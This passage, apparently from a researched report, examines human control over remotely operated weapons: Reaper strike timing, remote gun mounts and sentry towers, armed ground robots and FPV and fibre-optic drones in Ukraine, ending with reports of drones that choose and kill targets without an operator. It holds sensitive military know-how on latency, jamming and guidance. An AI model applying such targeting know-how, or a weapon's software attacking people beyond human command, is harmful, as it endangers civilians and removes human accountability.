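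The crew can still stop the attack while the missile is in the air. The sensor operator moves the laser spot to empty ground, and the missile follows it. Damien Killeen, who commanded the squadron at Waddington, showed journalists a video of a crew doing this. The target had walked into a neighbouring compound after the launch, and the crew did not know who was inside, so they steered the Hellfire into an open area. The pilot can order this, and the controller or the commander can call for it if they speak up in time. The crew cannot divert a standard satellite-guided bomb this way, because it flies to coordinates they set before release.

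After impact, the crew keeps watching to assess the damage. They report what the missile hit and whether anyone else was hurt. The commander decides whether to fire again, and a second attack needs its own identification and clearance.

By this count at least half a dozen people can stop the attack, but they mostly rely on the same video and on the crew's description of it, so one early mistake can mislead all of them. Crews had watched for hours before the mistaken strikes in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021.

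### A moving car

Crews sometimes fire at moving vehicles. In August 2015, a missile from a British Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff, as he travelled in a vehicle near Raqqa in Syria. This account comes from a parliamentary report reproduced in *United Kingdom, The Government's Policy on the Use of Drones*, part of a collection of legal cases from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

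At the upper end of Thirtyacre's range, the delay is one second in each direction. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) moves 15 metres while a picture travels to the crew, and another 15 metres while the crew's command travels to the aircraft. Together, the two delays put the command 30 metres behind the car.

The missile's flight takes much longer. The test missile of February 2001 hit its tank after about 17 seconds, according to Jalopnik's *The Q-1 Predator Became A History-Changing Deadly Missile Slinger 15 Years Ago*. A shot from further away takes longer, so this example assumes 25 seconds, during which the car travels 375 metres. A missile aimed at the car's position at launch would land 375 metres behind it, perhaps next to someone else's car, so the laser has to stay on the car until impact.

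Holding it there by hand over a satellite link is harder than it sounds. If the sensor operator keeps the crosshairs exactly on the car in the delayed picture, the laser falls behind the real car by this distance:

distance behind = speed × (picture delay + command delay)

With a delay of one second each way, the car travels 15 × 2, or 30 metres. With the minimum delay of 0.24 seconds each way, it travels about 7 metres, which is longer than most cars. Dougherty and colleagues, two of them at the Air Force Institute of Technology, simulated this problem for vehicles moving at up to 50 feet per second, about the speed of the car in this example. The average miss grew in proportion to both speed and delay. They left out picture quality, operator error and any last-second correction by the weapon, and they complained that they had no real measurements of the delay. The proportion follows from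 simple geometry and does not depend on those details.

An operator can aim ahead of a car that keeps a steady speed, but not reliably ahead of one that is about to brake. It works better for the sensor operator to select the car in the video and let software on the aircraft keep the camera and laser on it. The satellite delay doesn't affect this onboard tracking, so the laser stays close to the car even though the crew sees the video late.

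The full delay still applies to the crew's decisions. Suppose the car is approaching a group of people and the crew wants to steer the missile away. The crew might take three seconds to notice the people and react, and the missile might take another three to turn far enough. Both numbers are assumptions, chosen only to show how the time adds up.

| Seconds after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 17 | The people come into the camera's view |
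| 18 | The picture reaches the crew |
| 21 | The sensor operator commands the laser to move |
| 22 | The command reaches the aircraft and the laser spot moves |
| 25 | The missile lands clear of the people |

Under these assumptions, the crew can respond only to events in the first 17 seconds after launch. At that point, the missile has eight more seconds to fly and the car has 120 metres left to travel. If the pilot stops to ask a commander what to do, the cutoff comes earlier. Even if the crew reacted instantly and the missile could turn on the spot, the crew would have no influence over the final two seconds.

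### What the aircraft does by itself

An autopilot usually flies the Reaper during the long middle part of a mission. It holds the height, speed and heading the pilot sets, and can also follow a route the crew programmed and can change during the flight. Tracking software can keep the camera on a car. The missile steers itself towards the laser spot.

If the command link fails, the aircraft automatically follows a lost-link flight plan that the crew loaded before take-off. A typical plan has it circle in a safe area until the link returns, or fly back towards the airfield, where the local crew can take over by direct radio. NASA had to show that its Reaper would get home safely without the link before it could fly the aircraft over the western United States to map wildfires. Its planners also listed emergency landing sites within a 50-mile glide of the route.

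None of this automation performs the critical functions. The software follows the car but does not identify who is in it or determine whether he is a lawful target, and the lost-link plan does not include an attack. If the link breaks before launch, the crew therefore cannot fire. A break after launch is more dangerous because the missile is already in flight and the crew can no longer steer it away, whether or not the laser stays on the car.

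### What the crew cannot see

Pestana compared his forward view to looking down a pipe with one eye. The nose camera, which is used for flying, gave him a 30-degree view with no depth perception or peripheral vision. He also could not hear the engine, smell leaking fuel or feel the aircraft move. The sensor operator studies targets with a different camera, which can zoom in much further to show more detail over a smaller area.

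A camera six kilometres from a car and zoomed to a view one degree wide covers about 105 metres of road. The car in the example would travel more than three times that distance while the missile was in the air, so when the pilot fires, the place where the missile will land is outside the picture. The crew may learn what is there from another aircraft, a map or troops on the ground. The Reaper also carries a radar that covers a much wider area than the video and can pick out moving vehicles, but the crew cannot tell from a radar return whether the people at a bus stop are children.

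The link also limits the quality of the picture. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists low resolution, slow updates and a small field of view among the problems that operators face. It also found that better displays, such as those that lay graphics over the video or predict where the camera will point, could partly make up for the loss. Baghal writes in a paper for the US Air Force's staff college that satellite capacity had not kept pace with the data from new sensors. Airwars reports that British crews who met a parliamentary committee included better sensors among their requests.

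The British Ministry of Defence has argued that Reaper crews understand the scene better than pilots flying overhead, because they usually watch a place for a long time before and after an attack. The ministry was defending its drones against criticism, but Ben Emmerson, then the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, agreed that long observation can reduce the risk to civilians. The argument is stronger for a house that a crew has watched for a week than for a car that has just turned onto an unfamiliar road, where the crew knows the car well but knows little about the surroundings.

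### The fleet in 2026

Long observation also requires that nobody shoots the aircraft down. The Reaper was a product of the years after 2001, when American drones mostly flew over countries with few air defences. The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a very different setting. The US Air Force had 182 Reapers in October 2025 and about 135 by June 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028*. Air Force Times' *Air Force dubs MQ-9 the MVP of Epic Fury* (2026) reports that this is 54 below the service's long-standing minimum of 189.

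Counts of the losses differ. In May, Air Force Times reported 24 in the Iran campaign. In June, The Washington Times (2026) reported 28, citing the Congressional Research Service, plus 17 that the Houthi movement in Yemen had shot down over nine years, for a total of 45. In August, TechRadar's *$1.3 billion lost as 45 US MQ-9 Reaper drones were decimated* attributed all 45 to the Iran war, probably mistaking the combined total for the Iran count. The fleet has shrunk by 47 aircraft since October, more than either Iran count explains, and retirements may account for some of the difference.

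Despite the losses, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, called the Reaper the campaign's "most valuable player". The service began buying unused Reapers from General Atomics, according to Trevithick and Altman's *USAF Scrambling To Buy What Few MQ-9 Reapers It Can Find*. The Air Force had put off replacing the Reaper for years. It shelved one replacement project in 2012 and bought nothing after a 2020 request to industry, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force MQ-9 fleet drops to 135 aircraft after Iran combat losses* (2026). On 11 May 2026 it issued requirements for a successor.

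By September the Air Force had brought the successor's timetable forward and wanted a cheaper aircraft that it could better afford to lose, according to *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (Scanlon, 2026). *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran* (Novelly, 2026) reports a planned price of about $10 million for this Massed Modular Aircraft, excluding sensors and other systems. TechRadar's total works out at about $29 million for each lost Reaper. Some members of Congress want to keep the Reapers in the meantime. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to limit retirements and enlarge the fleet by 2028, and at the end of September Congress was still considering legislation to halt the retirements, according to *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (Stassis, 2026).

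## Remote gun mounts, border towers and armed ground robots, from the 2000s

While Reaper crews worked thousands of miles from their targets, other soldiers used remote control to fire guns only a few feet away. The gunner on an American armoured truck in Iraq or Afghanistan usually stood in a roof hatch, where he was exposed to snipers and bombs and could be crushed if the truck rolled over. A remote weapon station keeps the machine gun on the roof but moves the gunner to a seat inside, where he aims with a camera and a joystick. Border towers and small tracked robots carry similar mounts.

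### How a remote weapon station works

The US Army's standard model is the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station, or CROWS, now made by the Norwegian company Kongsberg. *Weapon system moves Reserve gunners to the safety of the backseat* (Sauret, 2017) reports that the Army issued many of them temporarily in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2005 and 2009 and later made them permanent equipment. It gives a price of $190,000 each. Kongsberg's *PROTECTOR CROWS* reports more than 17,000 deliveries to US forces.

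A motorised cradle on the roof holds either a grenade launcher or one of three types of machine gun. A daylight camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder are mounted beside the weapon. The gunner sits inside with a joystick, a panel of switches and a screen with a crosshair, all connected by cable to the equipment on the roof.

A gunner looking for an armed man on a hillside can turn the camera by hand or have the mount sweep a programmed sector, but he has to notice the man himself. He then zooms in and decides whether the man is a lawful target. After he puts the crosshair on the man and measures the range with the laser, the computer calculates where the gun should point.

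The camera and the gun move separately, according to Small Arms Defense Journal's *Oshkosh Defense Joint Light Tactical Vehicle With Remote Weapon Station*. The gunner keeps the crosshair on the target while the computer adjusts the gun for the ammunition, the range and the tilt of the vehicle, and aims ahead if the target is moving. A truck travelling at 25 miles per hour covers about 11 metres a second, so if the bullets take a second and a half to arrive, the gun has to point about 17 metres in front of it. Motors keep the gun steady while the gunner's vehicle drives over rough ground. Tracking software can follow a target moving at up to 25 miles per hour, even when it passes behind something.

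By this stage the machine does nearly all the aiming. The gunner still has to arm the weapon and pull the trigger, and the mount has safeguards against some of his mistakes. The Army maps each type of vehicle and loads a file of zones in which the gun must not fire, for example because an antenna is in the way. According to Scheneck's *XM153 CROWS Vehicle Integration*, gunners can override some of these zones but not others, and some zones apply only to particular hatches. Håland, a military writer formerly with the Norwegian army, writes that in Kongsberg's Protector family, which includes CROWS, the order to fire travels as a plain electrical signal on its own cable, so that a software error cannot set off the gun.

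These safeguards protect the vehicle and its crew. They cannot distinguish fighters from civilians, and they leave the choice of target to the gunner.

### What the gunner gained and lost under armour

In late 2009, the Army compared military police who had CROWS with others who fired from the hatch behind armoured shields. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reviewed the results and judged CROWS effective. It protected the gunner better and was more accurate at long range from a moving vehicle.

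The CROWS crews, however, struggled to spot people close to the vehicle and to keep track of their surroundings. They were also slower to work out where enemy fire was coming from, because they lacked the sights and sounds that reach a gunner in an open hatch. The daylight camera covers 47 degrees at a time and the thermal camera only 10. Gunners can still see all the way round by turning the mount, as a sergeant quoted by Sauret points out, but a full circle takes eight views with the daylight camera and 36 with the thermal camera, while a gunner in the hatch can turn his head towards a noise.

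One unit in Afghanistan used a cable and a second screen to show vehicle commanders what their gunners saw. In the summer of 2013, Specialist Zachary Cline was at the controls of a CROWS when the Taliban ambushed his convoy, and he put the crosshair on what looked like a legitimate target. His commander, watching the same picture from the front seat, ordered him not to fire, and they decided that it was not a threat. In the U.S. Army's *CROWS second screen boosts situational awareness for vehicle crews* (2014), Cline said that alone he would probably have made the same decision, "but I might not have". His unit was campaigning for more of these screens, so it had a reason to tell the story, but the benefit is plausible. Before the second screen, a gunner with a year or two of experience was often the only person who could see the target, and he had to describe it aloud to anyone who might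 correct him.

### Border towers in Israel and South Korea

Israel's Sentry Tech system, made by Rafael, puts machine guns on towers along the Gaza fence, and observers activate them from a command centre, according to Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns*. The towers are about 15 feet tall, and an armoured shelter on top conceals the gun. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) adds that the gun's camera can see at night, that a radar helps in fog, and that most of the operators are women. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes soldiers at the Nahal Oz base watching screens around the clock in a windowless room a couple of miles from a gun they controlled.

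When Israel introduced the towers, the operator needed a commanding officer's approval to fire, at least at first. The officer was a second person in the decision, much like Cline's commander, but the approval requirement seems to have been a rule for the soldiers and not a feature of the gun.

Controlling many guns from one room also made that room a target. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to disable guns and communications equipment along the fence, then overran the Nahal Oz base and killed or abducted many of the observers.

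Israel has also installed remote-controlled guns in the West Bank, some of them to fire tear gas and other riot-control rounds. A shopkeeper there told the Los Angeles Times (2022) that people no longer opened their windows or doors. The Palestine Chronicle's *‘See-Fire’*, citing Israeli Army Radio, reports a later plan to bring a system used at Gaza since 2008 to the West Bank, including settlement entrances. The outlet is strongly critical of Israel, but its source for the plan is an Israeli military broadcaster.

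South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun made by Samsung Techwin for the border with North Korea, became well known because people disagreed about whether it needed an operator. It combined a machine gun with cameras, a thermal imager and a laser rangefinder, and could detect intruders up to two and a half miles away. Several reports said it had an automatic mode, which Samsung denied. In 2007 the company said that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire". According to TribLive, the company also said that the person deciding whether to fire would be in a remote bunker, but the article cites experts who thought an operator could hack the robot to fire without a person's approval.

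Lawfare reviews the conflicting reports and concludes that outsiders cannot be sure whether there is an automatic mode. It also argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to such a mode if it existed. If that is right, their denials are weak evidence, but the reports of an automatic mode do not prove that soldiers ever used it.

The case of a similar Korean gun, the Super aEgis 2, is clearer. Its maker, DoDaam, and the South Korean military tested it in automatic mode, and its sensors detected people up to three kilometres away. The gun has many safety features to prevent accidental firing, but according to StrategyPage (2020), DoDaam can modify most of them at a customer's request to let software detect a person and fire. StrategyPage could not establish whether the gun had ever shot anyone in that mode.

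### Three armed robots in Iraq

In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. Each was a small tracked vehicle, made by Foster-Miller, with a light machine gun that a soldier controlled through a terminal. *Gun-toting robots* recounts that soldiers placed them behind sandbags and had orders to keep them in fixed positions, although the robots could have gone first down a dangerous street.

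The Army was concerned about unintended movement. *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008) reproduces a Popular Mechanics report in which Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground equipment, said he understood that a gun had started moving when it should not have. He also confirmed that no robot had ever opened fire unintentionally. Some news sites reported this as a robot rebellion, but Foster-Miller's spokeswoman told Gizmodo there had been three incidents. One involved a loose wire, another a broken solder joint, and in the third a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill.

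Even a loose wire on a robot armed with a machine gun is alarming when friendly soldiers are nearby, because the operator can still fire but loses control of where the gun points. A Foster-Miller vice president complained to National Defense that a robot that had to stay still might as well be a gun on a tripod. He also thought the Army was stuck, because it needed enough armed robots to train with before it could work out how to use them. The Army had wanted 80 more, but they were never built.

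It later returned to the idea with larger vehicles. In July 2020 it chose Kongsberg's wireless fire control for two experimental robotic combat vehicles, the lighter of which carried a CROWS. The software lets one operator control several weapons, according to EDR Magazine's *Kongsberg renews names and products*. That year in Colorado, soldiers held live-fire trials of crewed vehicles working with armed uncrewed ones, and researchers measured how much the crews trusted the machines (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*).

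### Armed robots in Ukraine

Ukraine first used ground robots mainly to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, and most of them still do that work. Aerial drones have made movement near the front so dangerous that the army would rather lose a machine than a soldier. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including supply and evacuation as well as combat. The director of Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, expected demand for about 40,000 robots in 2026, at least 10 to 15 per cent of them armed. That would be 4,000 to 6,000 armed robots, but the forecast comes from a company that sells robots. Noone's *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (September 2026) put the number of Ukrainian ground robots of all kinds at several thousand.

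In the best-known case, a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, defended a road junction against Russian attacks for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Drones overhead spotted movement and passed target information to its operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Defense Magazine's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Held Key Position Against Russian Assaults for 45 Days* reports that he was about 10 kilometres away. Software alerts the operator of such a robot to heat or movement, so he does not have to watch a screen all day. NV reports that the operator of a similar robot guarding a road identified three Russian soldiers and opened fire.

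Ukraine has also used armed robots to attack. In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that robots and drones had taken an enemy position without infantry for the first time. 404 Media found some support for the claim in the *Wall Street Journal*, which had described a fight between Ukrainian ground robots and Russian drones. But the *Journal* did not mention a surrender, and Ukrainian soldiers later went in to secure the position. Noone describes a smaller action near Dobropillya, in which operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad.

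Other attacks have failed. Russian drones defeated 28 armed robots that Ukraine sent towards Russian lines without any soldiers, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Russia also has armed ground robots, including the Kuryer, which can carry a heavy machine gun or a flamethrower.

Most of the success stories come from manufacturers, army units or the Ukrainian government, all of which have reasons to publicise them. These sources agree, though, that a person normally gives the order to fire. In a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, the deputy commander of a Ukrainian tank battalion said that robots could move and detect the enemy by themselves, but that an operator had to make the final decision because a robot might attack a civilian. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) also describes ground robots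 as mostly remotely operated.

### Less delay, and less time

Ground gunners hardly notice the delay that troubles Reaper crews. A cable a few metres long connects a CROWS to its gunner, tower operators are a few miles from their guns, and robot operators often use a short radio link or a fibre-optic cable. Many Ukrainian robots now use Starlink, which adds little delay because its satellites are in low orbit. According to Noone, Starlink has made longer robot missions possible, partly because it is harder to jam than ordinary radio.

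But the ground gunner has much less time than a Reaper crew, which may watch a car for hours while a commander and a lawyer consider the attack. In an ambush, Cline had seconds, and only one other person could check his choice. After firing, a gunner can only hold back the next burst, while a sensor operator can sometimes steer a missile away. A tower operator who knows the ground has more chance to ask a commander, unless the intruder is already close to the fence.

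Short radio and cable links still fail. The maker of the Droid robots is developing a system to bring them back if they lose contact. Another option is to let a robot keep fighting on its own, and the British researcher Robert Tollast expects Ukraine to work hard on autonomy. Driving may be the harder part to automate, since even good machine vision struggles with the churned-up ground at the front, though a robot already parked at a junction avoids that problem.

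### Who can check the setting

The step from remote to automatic fire can be small for a stationary gun. Software can already detect a person, track them and aim. If the gun fires on an electronic command, a programmer may only need to let the software send that command. A separate firing cable, like the one Håland describes, makes automatic fire harder on a crewed vehicle. On a robot, the order to fire has to arrive by radio or data cable, and onboard electronics must then fire the gun.

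Published descriptions often leave unclear how much autonomy a weapon's users allow it. UNITED24 Media credits the Droid TW-7.62, a lighter model, with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". The Lowy Institute describes its maker's software as helping operators detect people. Both accounts could be accurate, since the Droid, like the Altius drone, may be able to do more than its users allow.

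Brochures, export documents and captured examples show which sensors these weapons carry and whether their software can recognise people. Video and wreckage can show that a weapon fired, but a video looks the same whether an operator or the software gave the command. In Al Jazeera's *What do Ukraine’s robot soldiers mean for the future of warfare?*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh notes that observers often have to take militaries at their word about human involvement.

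An inspector with access to the gun could trace the firing circuit and test whether the gun can fire without an operator's command. A physical switch that breaks the circuit would be fairly convincing evidence that it can't, more so than a software lock, which the army could change the next day. To find out what happened in a particular attack, investigators would need a trustworthy log that matched each shot to an operator's command. Armies hold those logs and have reasons to keep them secret, since they could also reveal how operators work and when their links fail.

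## Remotely piloted attack drones in Ukraine, from 2022

The Russian and Ukrainian armies began using first-person-view (FPV) drones in late 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, and by 2023 they depended on them. The usual FPV is a quadcopter 7 to 12 inches across, with a front camera and up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Its pilot wears goggles that show the camera's picture and flies the drone into the target. The explosion destroys any log the drone carried, so outsiders learn who chose the target mainly from crews, officials and the wreckage of drones that failed to explode.

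In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025, more than 500 were making 4.5 million FPVs a year, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. Molloy puts Ukraine's use at about 10,000 a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. Fried, in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, estimates it at 10,000 drones of all kinds a day. Molloy attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties to small drones, while other estimates run from 60 to 70 per cent. None of these casualty figures separates FPVs from drones that drop bombs and return.

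### The crew and the final dive

The pilot is often not the person who finds the target. RSI Europe, a Lithuanian drone maker, describes the navigator as the central figure in the team, and in practice the navigator also leads it. The navigator watches the FPV drone's video on a separate screen, usually alongside video from an observer drone overhead, and talks to the operations centre that supplies targets. An explosives engineer arms the drone, and if a second drone has to relay the radio signal, someone has to fly that too. The observer drone has its own crew of two or three.

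*Crash and burn*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, describes a similar team of a commander and three or four operators, whose training draws on the war in Ukraine.

If the observer drone's crew sees a soldier enter a ruined house, the operations centre passes the target to the navigator, who guides the pilot there by landmarks because the cheapest FPVs have no compass or satellite navigation. The pilot sees a narrow, grainy picture and cannot hover to study it, since these drones are based on racing models that fly fast and are hard to hold still. The navigator may say that the target is behind a building or to the right of a tree. RSI Europe's analyst, Liudvikas Jaškūnas, says the pilot may never see the target directly and has to trust the navigator.

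The Times' *Inside Ukraine's deadly drone war* describes one of these dives. A co-pilot shouted directions while the pilot flew the drone toward a Russian soldier, who heard it, stood up in his foxhole and grabbed his rifle a second before the video ended.

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with an FPV team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025 and kept a tally of its results. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that the drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded on 43 per cent of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down the drone on 31 per cent. Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about caused about 3 per cent of sorties to fail, and interference from other drones caused at least another 3 per cent to fail. On about 10 per cent, the drone hit the target but the warhead failed. If these categories do not overlap,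 crashes, misses and flat batteries would account for the remaining tenth or so.

The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions the team turned down because of weather, faults or jamming. Most targets had already been hit by a mortar or another drone. These figures come from one team in one of the hardest sectors, and later drones have better radios, so they are a poor guide to the whole front in 2026.

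### A shorter chain of approval

An FPV attack usually moves much faster than a Reaper strike. In ideal conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from the first request to the strike. Higher command requested the sorties. The team could decline if it knew the drone would fail, but commanders sometimes insisted on a flight into almost certain jamming.

Neither Jajcay nor Jaškūnas describes a lawyer or a formal estimate of civilian harm in this sequence. Ukrainian brigades may cover both in standing orders, and the law of war binds the crew either way. But orders written in advance cannot account for a civilian who has just walked into the house. The navigator, the pilot and whoever is watching the observer drone's video are the people in a position to notice.

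An observer drone gives the FPV team one advantage over the Reaper crew, a view of the target from a second angle.

A pilot with good video and a working link can still break the law. Russian drone crews in the Kherson region could see whom they were attacking, and in May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that they had deliberately attacked civilians and that the killings amounted to the crime against humanity of murder.

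### Why the link fails just before impact

Jajcay considers the radio link the greatest obstacle to using FPVs successfully. The radio signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the ground can block them. Over perfectly flat ground, the curve of the Earth sets the maximum distance between pilot and drone:

d = 3.57 (√h1 + √h2)

Here d is the distance in kilometres, and h1 and h2 are the heights in metres of the pilot's antenna and the drone. The formula adds the antenna's distance to the horizon to the drone's. With a 10-metre antenna, the pilot can reach a drone flying at a height of 100 metres up to about 47 kilometres away. When the drone descends to 2 metres, the limit drops to about 16 kilometres. Radio waves bend slightly around the Earth, which adds roughly 15 per cent to both figures.

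Sixteen kilometres would be plenty for Jajcay's team, which often flew from up to 10 kilometres away, but real ground has hills, buildings and trees that can block the line of sight. If a line of trees 15 metres tall stands half a kilometre from the target, on the pilot's side, a pilot 10 kilometres from the target loses line of sight to the drone when it descends below about 16 metres. A drone diving at 45 degrees and 60 kilometres an hour would hit the ground a little over a second later. A truck travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers about 20 metres in that time.

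Pilots sometimes make the drone climb, point it at the target and let momentum carry it the rest of the way. This can work against a parked truck, but it is much less accurate against a doorway or a basement entrance.

Jamming also gets worse as the drone approaches its target. A jammer on the target vehicle may be 100 metres from the drone while the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres away. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a jammer of equal power would reach the drone with a signal 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's. A relay drone high above the battlefield helps the pilot's signal get past hills and trees, but it helps less against a jammer beside the target.

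Crews have responded to jamming by changing frequencies. In 2023 they mostly used two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they had spread out between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and newer radios hop between frequencies. Molloy reports that jammers along the front cannot cover the whole range.

Ukraine's remotely steered attack boats carry explosives and a camera and usually receive commands by satellite, so hills and trees don't block the control signal. They sank the Russian missile ship Ivanovets off Crimea in February 2024. However, satellite control depends on the operator to provide coverage. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellites, said he had refused an urgent request in 2022 to extend coverage to Sevastopol for an attack on the Russian fleet.

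### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it. The cable carries video back to the pilot and commands out to the drone, so jamming has no effect and the picture does not break up when the drone goes behind a hill. Wire-guided bombs in the Second World War worked on the same principle, but their wires were far shorter and did not carry live video.

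Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, first documented a Russian fibre-optic drone on 7 March 2024, and Molloy writes that Ukrainians copied it within a week. A Ukrainian manufacturer she interviewed said his company made its first in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. By January 2026, the typical range on both sides was 15 to 25 kilometres. Later reports put it at 40 to 50 kilometres, and some Russian drones may reach 65.

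While the cable is intact, the pilot can take longer to decide and can call off the attack until the drone is too close to turn away. Crews fly these drones down hallways and into basements, where a radio-controlled drone would lose its signal, and look at who is there. They also land them beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass. A pilot with a clear picture can more easily notice that the vehicle is an ambulance, but may still choose to attack it.

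If the cable snags or tangles, the pilot loses all control of the drone, so it cannot easily circle a target or double back. The spool is also heavy, which leaves less capacity for explosives. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, the drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Jajcay wrote in June 2025 that 10 kilometres of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone, that Ukraine never had enough cable-guided drones, and that several operators he knew resisted using them.

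### Letting software finish the attack

With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target in the video, and software on the drone tracks it and steers towards it. If the link fails during the dive, the drone continues towards the target. The pilot has still chosen the target, so a human remains in the loop. The Walleye bomb of 1967 worked in much the same way.

Ukrainian officials told Reuters in 2024 that they were using drones with such software from NORDA Dynamics to get through jamming, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. In May 2025, Russian developers announced mass production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has picked, the Institute for the Study of War reports. In June 2026, Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1583* described a new Ukrainian AI defence centre that was working on guidance for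 the last seconds of flight.

UNITED24 Media cites a claim that AI-assisted targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. A gain is plausible, because software can take over the hardest part of the flight just as the link becomes unreliable. But the outlet is a Ukrainian government project, and the figure describes the best result.

Terminal guidance reduces the pilot's ability to change his mind about an attack, especially if he hands over control far from the target. At 60 kilometres an hour, a drone reaches its target in six seconds if it locks on from 100 metres away, and in a minute if it locks on from a kilometre away. While the link works, a well-designed system can let the pilot cancel the lock. Once the link fails, he cannot respond if a child runs up to the targeted truck or a targeted soldier raises his hands. He also cannot correct the software if it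 switches from the marked truck to a similar one beside it.

Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing contact, but according to Just Security, operators had to give up control only at the final dive. This short handover takes away little more control than the pilot would lose if trees blocked the drone's signal, and it makes the drone more likely to hit the target he chose.

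### Spiderweb and the V2U

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. The attack, called Operation Spiderweb, destroyed or damaged around 40 Russian warplanes, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Ukraine gave a similar figure, but US officials told Reuters at the time that up to 20 had been hit and about 10 destroyed.

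Accounts of the operators' role differ slightly. Just Security reports that people selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could continue without a signal, identify and prioritise targets through their cameras, and explode on impact. According to a Business Insider report carried by the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine said the drones used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost the signal.

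If the operator had already marked a particular bomber, the software was providing terminal guidance. If it could search the airfield for any bomber, it was selecting a target from a group that people had chosen, which US policy may still count as semi-autonomous. Nobody has published how many drones finished their attack without an operator's control. The targets were unusually easy to recognise, because large bombers parked at a military base are hard to mistake for anything else and planners knew where they would be. Success there is therefore weak evidence that the same software could safely choose between trucks on a public road.

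The Russian V2U drone, which entered combat in February 2025, appears to go further. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can find, select and attack a target without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has good access to captured Russian drones, but also an interest in making them sound alarming. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes Beskrestnov examining a crudely built Russian drone, with a wingspan of just under 1.5 metres, that could also find and attack targets by itself. A camera and a computer in such a drone show that it could run recognition software, but an examiner has to read the code or test it to learn what the software would attack.

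### The test near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a Ukrainian test two years earlier. The account came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to the magazine at a Ukrainian embassy event. Ten quadcopters flew to the front in what he called "Terminator mode". According to Tom's Hardware, he said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes this mode as an instruction to destroy anything in a given area.

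Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. Ars Technica called it a one-time test.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, people chose the area and the time, and the software chose whom to attack. Such a system would clearly be an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Crews later sent piloted drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten machines had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

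The evidence is thin, however, because it depends on one man who sells drones, and Small Wars Journal treats the deaths as unconfirmed. The inspection could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but not what the software had recognised or whether a soldier had been wounded or trying to surrender when the drone struck. Even if a commander is confident that a stretch of the front holds no civilians, "everything" there can include other people the law protects, such as medics and the wounded.

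News outlets called these the first killings by fully autonomous drones. Kargu-2 drones may have killed autonomously in Libya earlier, but Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) pointed out that the United Nations report left it unclear whether they had killed anyone.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that AI had guided the drone without an operator. Its sources were Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, according to Meduza's summary of the report, *NYT* (2026).

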